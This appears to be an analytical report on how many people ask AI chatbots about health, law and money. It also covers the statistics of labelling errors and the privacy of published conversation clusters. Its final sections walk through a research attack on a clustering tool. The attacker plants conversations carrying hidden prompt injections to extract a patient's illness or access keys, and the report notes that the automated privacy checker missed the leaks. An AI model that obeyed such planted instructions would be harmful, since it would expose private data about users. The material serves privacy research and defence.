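Iscenko and colleagues emphasise that some categories make up a much larger share of conversations than of people's time. For government services and civic obligations, the share of Americans' personal conversations is almost twenty times the share of their time. But people spend very little time on these things. If they took up 0.1% of people's time, they would still make up only about 2% of conversations. Google's *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* adds that 40.1% of conversations about government services and civic obligations concern licences, fines, fees and taxes, and 15.4% concern social services. Immigration and visas are also a common theme, but Google's breakdown does not list them separately.

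About half of the legal, financial, medical and government conversations took place outside 9 to 5 on weekdays. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that AI is in effect keeping the offices open around the clock. However, if conversations were spread evenly over the week, 76% would fall outside office hours, or 64% allowing for eight hours of sleep a night. People therefore seem to ask these questions disproportionately during office hours, perhaps because that is when they are dealing with the bank or the council.

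Anthropic publishes the most detailed data, with shares for nearly 1,200 topics on Claude. The trade website Stablecoin Insider lists the United States shares for May 2026 in its report *How People Use LLMs for Finance in 2026* (2026). Questions about money are spread widely across Anthropic's categories.

| Topic | Broader category | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Investment research | Buying and investing | 1.20% |
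| Personal finance | Accounting and bookkeeping | 0.37% |
| Portfolio management | Financial modelling | 0.32% |
| Taxation | Regulatory rules | 0.14% |
| Mortgages and loans | Buying and investing | 0.12% |
| Banking | Buying and investing | 0.10% |

These topics add up to 2.25%. The website's own total, 5.9%, is higher because it includes business accounting, automated trading and the whole of "buying and investing", which also covers choosing a car. The 2.25% still includes work by finance professionals.

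Stablecoin Insider also concludes, on weak evidence, that people ask about debt far more than about investments. It relies on the finding that 1.49% of conversations worldwide match the tasks of credit counsellors, but one broadly worded task, advising clients on financial matters, matches 1.37% of conversations by itself and probably accounts for most of that share.

The share of conversations about tax also varies with the time of year. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of the same data, puts it at 0.34% in April and 0.14% in May. Anthropic reports that tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A study based on a single week could therefore make tax look like a common subject or a negligible one. According to Government Technology's *How often did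 Americans turn to AI for help with their taxes* (2026), OpenAI reported four times as many tax-related searches on ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Some of that growth would have happened anyway as more people used ChatGPT, but nobody can tell how much without a total for all subjects.

Legal questions are also hard to count because many look like requests for writing. Free Systems found that Claude produced a document or took an action in about half of conversations about government filings, while nearly half of political conversations ended in an explanation. A tenant's request for a letter disputing a deduction from her deposit would probably count as writing, though she also needs to know whether the deduction was lawful.

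The closest available figure for legal questions to ChatGPT comes from volunteers recruited by Rutgers University. About 7.8% of their conversations involved politics, government or law, and 53% of those concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. That is about 4% of all conversations, or roughly 140,000 over the year. This figure includes tax returns and benefit claims as well as lawsuits, so the share about legal trouble alone must be smaller. About 47% of the panel had at least one conversation about politics, government or law, but some of them may have asked only about an election. Rutgers has published reports on health and politics but not on money.

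### People with a legal dispute

JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, carried out what they describe as the first large-scale study of how the public uses chatbots for legal help. Their report, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* (2026), is based on a survey of 3,287 people across the UK from late 2025 to January 2026. According to JUSTICE's announcement of the results, *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), 1,428 respondents had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those had used a chatbot to discuss it. That is 16% of people with a dispute and 7% of everyone surveyed. If the sample was random, the 16% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

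Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026) reports that 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used AI when they had a legal problem, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Many of the disputes involved housing, employment, debt, consumer problems or family law, areas that UK legal aid mostly doesn't cover. People commonly asked chatbots to explain legal jargon, check their lawyers' advice, draft complaints and emails, and offer reassurance.

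Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* reports that "only 6%" relied on a chatbot alone, but its wording could mean 6% of the 233 chatbot users or 6% of everyone with a dispute. In the first case, about 14 people relied on a chatbot alone, and JUSTICE is right to take the figure as a sign that chatbots supplement other help. In the second, about 86 people did, which is more than a third of the chatbot users.

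A survey about disputes also leaves out a lot of legal advice. Someone who asks how to write a will or fill in a visa form isn't in a dispute with anyone, but a mistake could still have serious consequences.

Companies that sell to lawyers or their clients report much higher figures. *Survey* (Hollenbeck, 2026), a blog post from the transcription company Rev, reports that 65% of Americans have turned to a chatbot for legal help. A survey of 1,000 people for the law firm Kolmogorov Law, published by the local news site KEYT, found that 56% of AI users had asked for legal advice. These questions cover any legal help at any time, so the figures should be higher than JUSTICE's. But Rev's figure is probably far too high for the country as a whole, because it is about twice the share of US adults who told KFF and Pew that they use chatbots for health, the most common subject in the Rutgers panel.

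Some other surveys measure attitudes but could be mistaken for evidence of use. The Legal Services Board (2026), which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, asked 1,000 members of its public panel about their attitudes to AI in legal services. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US adults, 27% supported AI giving personalised legal advice and 45% opposed it. People who oppose AI legal advice may still use it when they can't afford a lawyer.

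### Managing money

The most detailed survey on money is *AI Consumer Research*, which the research company Yonder carried out for the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In April 2026, Yonder surveyed 5,026 people online, all of whom had an everyday bank account, as about 98% of UK adults do. It set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing and internet ability. It asked whether people currently used "an AI-enabled tool to assist you with, or do, tasks" such as budgeting, managing debt or reviewing a pension. Among those who did at least one of these tasks, 16% used AI for it. Some may have been thinking of a feature in their banking app, so the share who ask a chatbot could be lower.

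Of these users, 72% had AI summarise, explain or simplify information, and 61% had it suggest what they should do. The 61% is about one adult in ten, the closest available estimate of how many people in the UK seek financial advice from AI. It also casts doubt on Yonder's description of current use as "mainly assistive", because people who ask what to do are asking for advice even if they make the final decision themselves.

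Yonder also found that 17% of people who had shopped for or used a financial product in the past year had used AI to help. Nearly half of those seeking debt advice had used it, but this group was small. Small groups can produce misleading headlines. *FCA* (Marchant, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Corporate Adviser, has the headline "One third of consumers using AI for pension advice". It reports that 5% of respondents had looked for pension advice and that 29% of those had used AI, which is about 73 people, or 1.5% of the sample.

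Depending on the financial product, 62% to 80% of people told Yonder that they had checked what the AI told them against other information, and 14% to 25% said they had followed its suggestion. These answers overlap, because someone can check a suggestion and then follow it. The published results on checking cover bank accounts, credit cards, insurance and investments, but not debt advice, where a mistake could lead to someone losing their home.

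The FCA also surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying them. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that four in five of the less experienced investors surveyed had used AI for help with investing. This is far above 16% mainly because the survey covered only young people interested in investing. A more worrying finding for safety is that 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on what AI told them.

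Commercial surveys in the UK give very different figures. The consultancy STRAT7 claims, in a report for financial brands, that more than half of adults use AI when they have a financial question. The lender Zable found that one in ten Britons use AI for financial planning, according to IFA Magazine's *Over 3 million Brits turn to AI for financial planning advice*. Both figures could be accurate, since planning is narrower than asking a question, but neither is as well documented as Yonder's.

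### Losses, court filings and complaints

PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) reports that in a 2025 Pearl.com survey of 2,000 US adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com connects people with human experts, so it benefits if they distrust chatbots.

A survey like this can't show that the advice was bad. Suppose a woman puts $1,000 into a broad stock fund because a chatbot suggested it, and a month later the fund is worth $880. She can truthfully report losing more than $100, even though the suggestion was ordinary and the fund may recover. Pearl.com's figure counts her loss but not other people's gains. It also doesn't show whether she would have lost less by following a friend, a human adviser or her own judgement. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who took advice from different sources and check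 what each chatbot told them.

The 19% figure is also hard to believe as a share of all adults. Only about one in ten UK adults asks AI for financial advice, and presumably most of them don't lose money as a result.

Court records are a source of evidence that doesn't depend on people's memories. KTVZ, a local news site in Oregon, recounts a well-known case from June 2023, in which lawyers gave a federal court in New York a brief that cited several decisions invented by ChatGPT. The judge sanctioned them. The case involved professionals, so it is weak evidence about people who represent themselves. Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch, because a judge can look them up. Court records miss people who never file anything, such as a tenant who got the wrong deadline from a chatbot.

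Even a complete list of filings with invented citations wouldn't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain them, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. Five hundred such filings in a year would be one in 1,000 if people had used AI for 500,000 filings, but one in ten if they had used it for 5,000. A court could estimate the rate by taking a random sample of filings, asking the people who submitted them whether they had used AI, and checking every citation.

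The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, estimates from a small early sample that AI contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. AI may have helped some people argue their case more clearly, but incorrect or excessive use can take up a lot of caseworkers' time. The sample covers only people who had already complained and then responded to an assessment, so the 35% doesn't apply to everyone with a money problem.

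In its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice across England and Wales, reports that some clients were harmed by acting on bad advice from chatbots, and that others refuse to believe a human adviser who contradicts the chatbot. The charity gives no numbers, and its clients aren't typical. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports that people who used chatbots for a dispute were more likely than others to seek help from Citizens Advice or a legal advice charity. Citizens Advice's advisers therefore probably meet more chatbot users than most people do, and fewer of those whose problem the chatbot solved.

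Complaints about the chatbots themselves are likely to be rare because people have few places to send them, so a low number would be poor evidence that the advice is usually right. Someone in the UK who loses money on investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot has no formal route to compensation. Only 40% of people in the FCA survey knew this, and 41% of those who use AI for their finances selected at least one form of protection that doesn't exist. In law, the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* lists clear routes to complain among the areas where protection is weakest.

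## Why do the estimates differ?

Published figures for health use range from under 2% to about half. They can all be right because each is a share of something different. The table lists them from smallest to largest. The only new figure comes from a Gallup poll, reported by PhillyVoice, that asked US adults about the past 30 days.

| Source | Figure | Share of | Population | Period | What counts |
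|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.6% | Conversations, filtered by user | Claude users | March–April 2026 | Asking what to do about a health matter |
| Chatterji and colleagues | 5.7% | Messages | Adults on consumer ChatGPT plans | May 2024–June 2025 | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
| *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* | 7.7% | Conversations | 1,252 paid volunteers in four countries | December 2022–February 2026 | Conversations in a health topic cluster |
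| Rutgers University | 10.2% | Conversations | US adults who volunteered | July 2025–June 2026 | Health as the main subject |
| Rutgers University | 22% | Conversations | Same panel | Same year | Any health conversation, including emotional support |
| OpenAI | 25% | Users | Weekly ChatGPT users | One week | "Healthcare", undefined |
| Gallup | 25% | People | US adults | Past 30 days | Saying they used AI for health information or advice |
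| KFF | 32% | People | US adults | Past year | Saying they sought health information or advice from AI |
| Yam | 34% | People | US adults | Ever | Choosing at least one of eight health reasons |
| Rutgers University | 49% | People | US adults who volunteered | July 2025–June 2026 | Health as a main or secondary subject |

The table has no row for Copilot because Costa-Gomes and colleagues report only shares of its health conversations. Their figure of "nearly one in five" for personal symptoms and conditions is one of these, and reading it as a share of all Copilot use would be a serious mistake.

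### Definitions and denominators

The smallest figure, 1.6%, counts only Claude conversations that asked for personal guidance about health. Personal guidance accounted for 5.9% of conversations, and 27% of those concerned health (0.059 × 0.27 = 1.6%). Someone who only asks what a drug does isn't counted. As a rough comparison, if a fifth of ChatGPT's health messages concerned a particular person's symptoms or condition, as in the Copilot study, the 5.7% would shrink to about 1.1%, close to the Claude figure.

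The estimates also depend on what else people use each product for. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the two companies' reports. More than 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, while personal use made up 42% of Claude conversations in February 2026. If every health question is personal, health accounts for about 8% of personal ChatGPT messages, and health guidance for about 4% of personal Claude conversations. The ratio between the products then falls from about 3.6 to about 2. This comparison is rough because the dates and units still differ, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from Claude's heavier use for work.

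Researchers can also get different figures from the same conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella estimated that health made up either 9.2% or 17.3% of Brazilian conversations, depending on how they grouped the clusters. In their later safety study of the same panel, they reported 11.6%.

### From conversations to people

The adults in the Rutgers panel averaged about 52 conversations. If each conversation had an independent 10.2% chance of being mainly about health, more than 99% of the panel would have had at least one health conversation (1 − 0.898^52 is about 99.6%). Only 49% did, even counting conversations in which health was a secondary subject.

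The estimates may differ partly because health conversations are concentrated among some people. Suppose everyone has 52 conversations, but 49% of people ask about health in a fifth of theirs and the rest never do. About 10% of all conversations would then be about health, but 49% of people would have had at least one health conversation.

The other possible reason is that many panelists have few conversations. Suppose everyone is equally inclined to ask about health, but 80% of people have four conversations and 20% have 244, so the average is still 52. Almost all the heavy users will have asked about health, but only 35% of the light users will have, so the share for the whole panel is 48%.

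Both examples fit the published totals almost equally well, and the truth is probably a mixture. The 49% would hardly change in the first example, but in the second it would rise as light users came to rely on ChatGPT more. Rutgers could largely settle which example is closer to the truth by publishing how many conversations people had and how many of those were about health.

The four-country panel has the same gap. Its members averaged 162 conversations each. If every conversation were equally likely to be about health, practically everyone would have had at least one health conversation, but only 754 of the 1,252 members (60.2%) did. At least 18% of the panel's health conversations came from 107 Brazilians, who make up less than 9% of its members. This is evidence that health conversations are concentrated among some members, but those 107 people may use ChatGPT a lot for everything.

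The gap is even wider for messages. In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If 5% of messages were about health and were spread randomly across users, about 74% of users would send at least one in a given week. OpenAI's figure is only one in four. Health messages can cluster because one person may send ten in a single conversation.

National surveys include people who don't use chatbots, which lowers their estimates. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) describes an earlier Pew survey in which 49% of US adults had used a chatbot. If that was still true in June, when 34% of adults told Pew they used one for health, then about 69% of chatbot users had done so. If chatbot use had grown by then, the true share would be somewhat lower.

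The survey results also rise with the period covered, from 25% for the past 30 days to 32% for a year and 34% for "ever", although the questions differ in other ways. OpenAI's survey doesn't fit this pattern, since three in five respondents had used AI for health in only three months. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* gives this as a share of US adults, as OpenAI does, but Axios describes the respondents as ChatGPT users. If Axios is right, three in five of the 49% of adults who have used a chatbot is about 29% of all adults, which would fit the other polls well.

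### How labelling errors distort a small share

Every figure that comes from conversations includes some labelling errors. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of true health conversations that the classifier labels as health. Specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves out. The measured share combines the health conversations that the classifier catches with the others that it wrongly adds:

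measured = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving this for the true prevalence gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for labels written by language models:

true prevalence = (measured + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

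Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity labels 6% of conversations as health. If its specificity is 98%, the true share is 0.04 / 0.88, or 4.5%. If its specificity is 95%, the true share is 0.01 / 0.85, or 1.2%. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, the numbers look like this:

| | Specificity 98% | Specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations truly about health | 455 | 118 |
| Of these, labelled as health | 409 | 106 |
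| Other conversations wrongly labelled as health | 191 | 494 |
| Total labelled as health | 600 | 600 |

A drop of three percentage points in specificity cuts the estimate by almost three quarters. Sensitivity matters much less: lowering it from 90% to 80% at 98% specificity raises the estimate only from 4.5% to 5.1%. This is because far more conversations are about other things, so even a low error rate among them produces many false positives.

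This problem gets worse as the category gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, reaches a tenth of the measured share. By that rule, a 6% health share can go uncorrected only if specificity is above 99.4%, and Anthropic's 0.01% share for voting advice only if specificity is above 99.999%.

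Few studies could show that their classifier is this good. To be reasonably confident that a classifier correctly excludes at least 99.4% of non-health conversations, researchers would have to label about 500 of them and find no false positives. For 99.999%, they would need about 300,000. OpenAI's researchers checked their classifiers on 149 conversations. Even if the health classifier had labelled none of the 140 or so non-health conversations as health, its false positive rate could still have been 2%. At that rate, and with 90% sensitivity, the true health share would be about 4% instead of 5.7%.

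Mental health use is harder to estimate. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the 23-fold gap between a strict definition, which gives 0.21% of 620,699 WildChat conversations, and a loose one, which gives 4.90%. Against human labels on 370 conversations, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. Using the formula to correct the 4.90% for those error rates gives a result slightly below zero, because a classifier with 95% specificity would flag 5% of conversations even if none concerned mental health.

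That can't be the true answer, since people plainly do discuss mental health with chatbots. More likely, the error rates don't apply to the 4.90% estimate. They imply that the classifier flagged about 14% of the 370 conversations, nearly three times its rate in the full dataset, so the check may have used a different threshold or a different mix of conversations. The published interval of 4.84% to 4.95% covers only sampling error, and the uncertainty from labelling must be far larger.

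Correcting for a model's errors works better when the category is common. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model found signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of 2,977 UK police incident logs. After the researchers adjusted for the errors that human reviewers had found, the estimate was 22.9% (interval 19.4% to 26.7%). Correction becomes meaningless when about one report in a thousand is a true case, according to *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports. The researchers therefore corrected only within the reports picked out by a first screen, 78% of which were true cases. A company could screen for medication questions in the same way, but it would also have to check how many the screen had missed.

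Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in automated customer transactions. When such a judge reports no faults, the true rate could still be high. A company that reports almost no dangerous dosing advice therefore needs to show that its classifier can recognise such advice.

The error rates also have to use the same unit as the figure they correct. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* reports shares of conversations, but its human check of health categories, which found 82% agreement, covered only one message from each of 100 conversations. A classifier that mislabels one message in ten could be more accurate on whole conversations, because the correct labels outnumber the errors, or less accurate, because a long conversation gives it more chances to make a mistake.

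A newer method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a version called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the model's labels to refine them. Suppose people read 1,000 conversations and find that 5% concern health, while the model says 6.5% for the same 1,000 and 6% for a million others. The model's rate for the million is half a point lower than for the 1,000, so the simplest version of the method lowers the human figure by half a point, to 4.5%. (The full method gives this adjustment a weight, chosen to reduce random error.)

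Both methods need human labels, and a large sample of machine labels can't make up for having few of them. If people find 10 errors among 500 non-health conversations, specificity is probably between 96.4% and 98.9%. If the classifier then labels 6% of all conversations as health-related, and its sensitivity is 90%, the true share could be anything from 2.8% to 5.5%, however many conversations it has labelled. The human labels should also come from a random sample of the same conversations, as they do at Pinterest. A company that won't let staff read its users' conversations has to take error rates from WildChat or from volunteers, and assume that the classifier makes the same mistakes on its other users' conversations.

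### Conversations missing from the counts

Correcting for labelling errors can't recover conversations that were never sampled. The ChatGPT and Copilot studies both leave out business accounts, and the ChatGPT study also leaves out anyone under 18 or not logged in, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Both studies therefore miss a nurse who checks a dose through a hospital's account. They also miss anyone using another company's symptom-checking app that sends questions to the model through a software connection called an API. The Rutgers figures and the American polls cover only adults.

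Estimates may also differ because some samples leave out deleted and temporary chats. Volunteers can't donate them, and whether a company's sample includes them depends on what the company keeps and for how long. These chats probably include many embarrassing questions. If a tenth of all chats were temporary and 20% of those concerned health, compared with 5% of the rest, the true share of chats about health would be 6.5%, but a study of saved chats would report 5%.

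Many people also use more than one assistant. Suppose a man asks one health question a week, alternating between ChatGPT and Gemini. Each company counts him as a health user only every other week, so both weekly figures understate how often he asks. Over a year he appears in both companies' totals, so adding them counts him twice, while a survey would count him once.

Figures from one product can't be used for another either. *ShareChat* (2025) applies one list of topics to conversations that users of five assistants had shared publicly. People were seeking information in 34% of requests to ChatGPT, 38% to Gemini and 43% to Grok, while Claude had the highest share of requests for technical help, at 17%. People choose which conversations to share, and the classifier was right only 82% of the time, so small differences between products mean little. But a company could be very wrong if it assumed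 that its users make the same kinds of requests as ChatGPT's.

### What a comparable figure has to state

Two health figures are comparable only if both reports give the following:

- the unit, and how many messages, conversations or people the sample contained
- the product, country, age group and types of account, including what the researchers left out
- the dates, and for a share of people, the length of time in which one health question was enough to count
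- the full definition, with the prompt or survey question and the treatment of secondary subjects
- the classifier's sensitivity and specificity for that category, in the same unit, with the number of human labels behind them
- the share before and after correction, with an interval that includes labelling error.

Studies that report the share of people who seek advice from AI assistants should also report how the number of conversations varies from person to person. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a few people use the assistants heavily or many use them lightly. For mental health, McBain and colleagues recommend separate figures for crises, conversations framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional or personal conversations, so that readers can compare estimates for the same kind of conversation.

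An adequate statement can be short, as in this invented example: "In March 2027, our classifier labelled 6.0% of 200,000 randomly chosen conversations as mainly about health. The sample came from adults' consumer accounts in the UK and excluded temporary chats. With users' permission, staff labelled a random 1,000 of these conversations and found that the classifier had 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Corrected for these error rates, the share is 4.5%." The company would still have to add the uncertainty interval and publish the classifier's prompt.

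## Can the published totals still expose a person?

Anyone can now read some of the clusters that Anthropic Insights produces. Anthropic released the results of its first three outside studies, which cover about 750,000 conversations, with *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The release contains cluster names, descriptions and counts, but no conversations. An outside audit found no way to identify a user from the release. But other researchers have shown that someone who plants conversations in the data can make a copy of the tool reveal a particular patient's illness.

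### What counts as exposure

Anthropic published the data with a threat model that lists the four harms it wants to prevent and describes the kind of attacker it expects.

| Harm | What the attacker learns | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity linkage | That a particular person used Claude, or discussed something with it | A named person used Claude to discuss their bankruptcy |
| Attribute disclosure | A sensitive, non-public fact about an identifiable person | A particular person has a serious medical condition |
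| Small-group disclosure | A fact about the members of a small, identifiable group | Something sensitive about one local religious congregation |
| Organisational disclosure | A non-public activity of an identifiable organisation | A company's unannounced product plans |

Attribute disclosure can harm someone who has never used Claude. If a reader worked out that Maria Kowalski's father takes a blood thinner, he would be the one exposed, even though she wrote the message.

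An attacker can do harm by narrowing a cluster to a small group of people, even without singling out one person. Anthropic sets no fixed size for that group because the harm depends on the subject. Narrowing a cluster about ending a relationship to twenty real people matters much more than doing the same with a cluster about swimming. Facts about very large groups don't count as harms. For example, millions of people are job hunting, so learning that some Claude users are among them doesn't expose anyone.

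The attacker in the threat model is a competent and motivated outsider, an idea Anthropic takes from British guidance on anonymisation. This person has the best available AI models and knows the study's questions, the dates it covered and how the tool works. They can also use anything the public can find, such as news archives, social media and public records.

### Working out a withheld number

Anthropic withholds small counts, but a reader can sometimes recover them by subtraction. Suppose a study sorts a cluster of 100 conversations by whether the user's frustration was "low", "medium" or "high", and reports 70% as "low" and 29% as "medium". The remaining conversation must be "high", even though the study withheld that count. In larger clusters, rounding makes the answer less exact. With 400 conversations, the same percentages could leave as many as eight in the "high" group.

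Anthropic doesn't treat a recovered count as a harm unless it leads to one of the four disclosures. That is reasonable for frustration, because the reader learns only that somebody was very frustrated. A recovered count could reveal more in a table that divided health conversations by town. If the table listed 212 conversations for Ashby, with 150 about medicines and 61 about test results, and withheld the count for addiction, the only other category, a reader could work out that one conversation was about addiction. In a small town, a neighbour might guess whose it was.

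Subtracting one study's totals from another's is less useful to an attacker because each study draws its own random sample. Anthropic says it would reconsider this risk if it ran several studies on the same sample or followed users over time.

### The Imperial College London audit

To test the August release, Anthropic gave the clusters and an earlier version of the threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which studies AI systems from an attacker's point of view. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and Anthropic offered more credits if it needed them. According to Anthropic, the lab could not re-identify any user or find any other violation of the threat model.

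The auditors did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the project. Anthropic doesn't consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the project and the link exposes none of them. It also thinks a company's private software is very unlikely to be identified this way, because the studies left out business customers. Its main response is to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, so that only extremely widely used software could be recognisable. It will also try the auditors' linking method on future releases before publishing them.

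The audit is good evidence about the clusters Anthropic released, because the auditors examined the real data, but it is weaker evidence about future studies. None of the three studies was specifically about health, law or money, and a study of medication questions would produce more sensitive clusters. The auditors also received finished results, so they could not influence what went into them.

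### When descriptions repeat people's words

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much private detail leaks when a tool describes clusters of conversations by quoting from them. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and gave each a 60% chance of containing canaries, which are unique, easily searched pieces of text such as invented email addresses, phone numbers and street addresses. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each with example quotations. A canary that appeared word for word in a description counted as a leak.

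Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96.2%) had descriptions that leaked at least one. But only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked.

Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and used software to mask anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a US postcode or a canary. Nothing leaked, but only 32 of the 54 clusters remained. Mehta didn't test the two protections separately, though masking probably prevented most of the leaks. Only two of the 52 clusters in the first run had not leaked, so if the clusters were the same, at least 30 of the remaining 32 would have leaked without masking.

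The result is less impressive because the masking software was set up to recognise the canaries. It wouldn't catch an identifying description such as "a school bus driver who has had two kidney transplants". CanaryBench is also weak evidence about Anthropic Insights, where a model writes each description from summaries instead of quoting. It does give companies a strong reason not to publish sample quotations from health conversations.

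### Planted conversations

The auditors at Imperial could read only what Anthropic published. In CLIOPATRA, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Annamalai and colleagues studied an attacker who also writes some of the conversations. They attacked a copy of the tool on their own computer with invented patients, so no real user was at risk.

Each test used 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and one synthetic conversation in which someone gave a patient's age, sex, symptoms and illness. The attacker knew the age, the sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the illness. The attacker added conversations similar enough to the patient's that the tool might group them together. The added conversations also contained hidden instructions to the models that write the summaries and descriptions, a technique called prompt injection. The researchers ran the test for 100 patients.

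An attacker can get around the minimum cluster size, which is meant to protect individuals, by filling a cluster with fake conversations. If the minimum is 50 conversations and the attacker has written 49 of them, the cluster is large enough to publish even though it contains only one real person.

The attacker could usually tell when the attack had failed, and made no guess then. When the copy ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker named an illness for 65 of the 100 patients and was wrong about only one. This result is the basis for the paper's headline claim that the attack extracts medical histories in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision.

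When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named an illness for 17 patients and was right every time. An AI model that guessed from the age, sex and symptom alone was right for fewer than a quarter of those patients. The 17% is a better guide to Anthropic's tool than the 65%, although Anthropic has since moved to newer models.

Several of the assumptions favoured the attacker:

- The patient's conversation was always among those the tool analysed.
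- The conversation stated the illness, along with the patient's age and sex.
- The attacker knew which models the tool used, its minimum cluster size and a list of 47 illnesses the patient might have.
- The attacker could read the finished cluster descriptions.

The attack also depends on the first summary including the illness. With Claude, the summary included the illness for 49 of the 100 patients, the patient's sex for 53 and their age for 22. Annamalai and colleagues count this as a privacy failure because the model had instructions to leave out personally identifiable information. But the examples in those instructions are names, places and contact details, and a summary of a health question that left out the illness would be of little use to anyone studying health.

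### Larger samples and failed checks

The attack becomes much less effective as the number of conversations grows, because the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the patient's cluster. In tests with Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attacker learned the illness of 26 of 100 patients when the tool analysed 1,000 conversations, 8 when it analysed 10,000 and 2 when it analysed 100,000. Because the last figure is based on only two successes, the true rate at 100,000 conversations could be from about 0.2% to 7%. Anthropic's outside studies each used about 250,000 conversations, so the rate in them may be even lower.

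Annamalai and colleagues regard even 2% as a serious breach, because a privacy protection has to work for everyone in the data. The few people it doesn't protect may be those with the most unusual illnesses, although the paper doesn't test this.

An attacker who doesn't know the minimum cluster size can plant more conversations, but the model that describes a cluster reads only a sample of it, so each added conversation makes the sample less likely to include the patient's. In one test, the researchers planted 1,000 conversations among 100,000, and with Claude models these shared a cluster with the patient's conversation 9% of the time. If the model reads 50 of those 1,001 conversations, the sample has about a 5% chance of including the patient's. The attack would therefore succeed for fewer than one patient in 200.

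The tool's automated privacy check did not stop the attack. The researchers ran it on 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a patient's illness in tests on four model families. It rejected none and gave more than half the safest score, 5 out of 5. Using a stronger Claude model as the checker made no difference. The checkers' reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and sex are common details, and that the illnesses were generic.

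Those reasons would make sense if 50 different people had written the conversations. A description of a middle-aged man with a cough and a history of lung cancer fits many men. But the attacker already knows which man to look for and has written the rest of the cluster, and neither fact appears in the description given to the checker. This also explains how the check could do so well in Anthropic's tests, which involved no such attacker.

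The staff who review descriptions before release might still notice one about a single patient, so the researchers tried a disguised version of the attack, in which the description looks like an ordinary request but still reveals the illness to the attacker. With Claude models, it worked for 25 patients in 100, compared with 26 for the undisguised version. When the planted conversations had reached the patient, about 15% of the descriptions still mentioned an age, sex or symptom. The researchers didn't test whether human reviewers would notice the others.

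The same approach worked on other kinds of secrets. In a test on 100 artificial coding conversations, again with Claude models, the attacker recovered 56 of the access keys users had included. These conversations were unusually easy targets because each user had asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that Microsoft's, OpenAI's and Google's systems are also vulnerable in principle, but they didn't test attacks on those systems. Systems that only assign conversations to fixed categories should be harder to exploit, because a classifier that can answer only "health" or "not health" can't print the name of an illness, whatever instructions someone hides in a conversation. An attacker could still use planted accounts to get a small group past a minimum size, and then try to learn something about the one real person in it.

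### Could anyone do this to the real system?

After Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned whether an attacker could do what the researchers had assumed. In its August threat model, Anthropic accepts that planting conversations is possible, but calls the difficulty "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the study's dates or questions. Enough of the planted conversations would then have to enter a random sample, land in the right cluster and get past both the automated check and the human reviewers.

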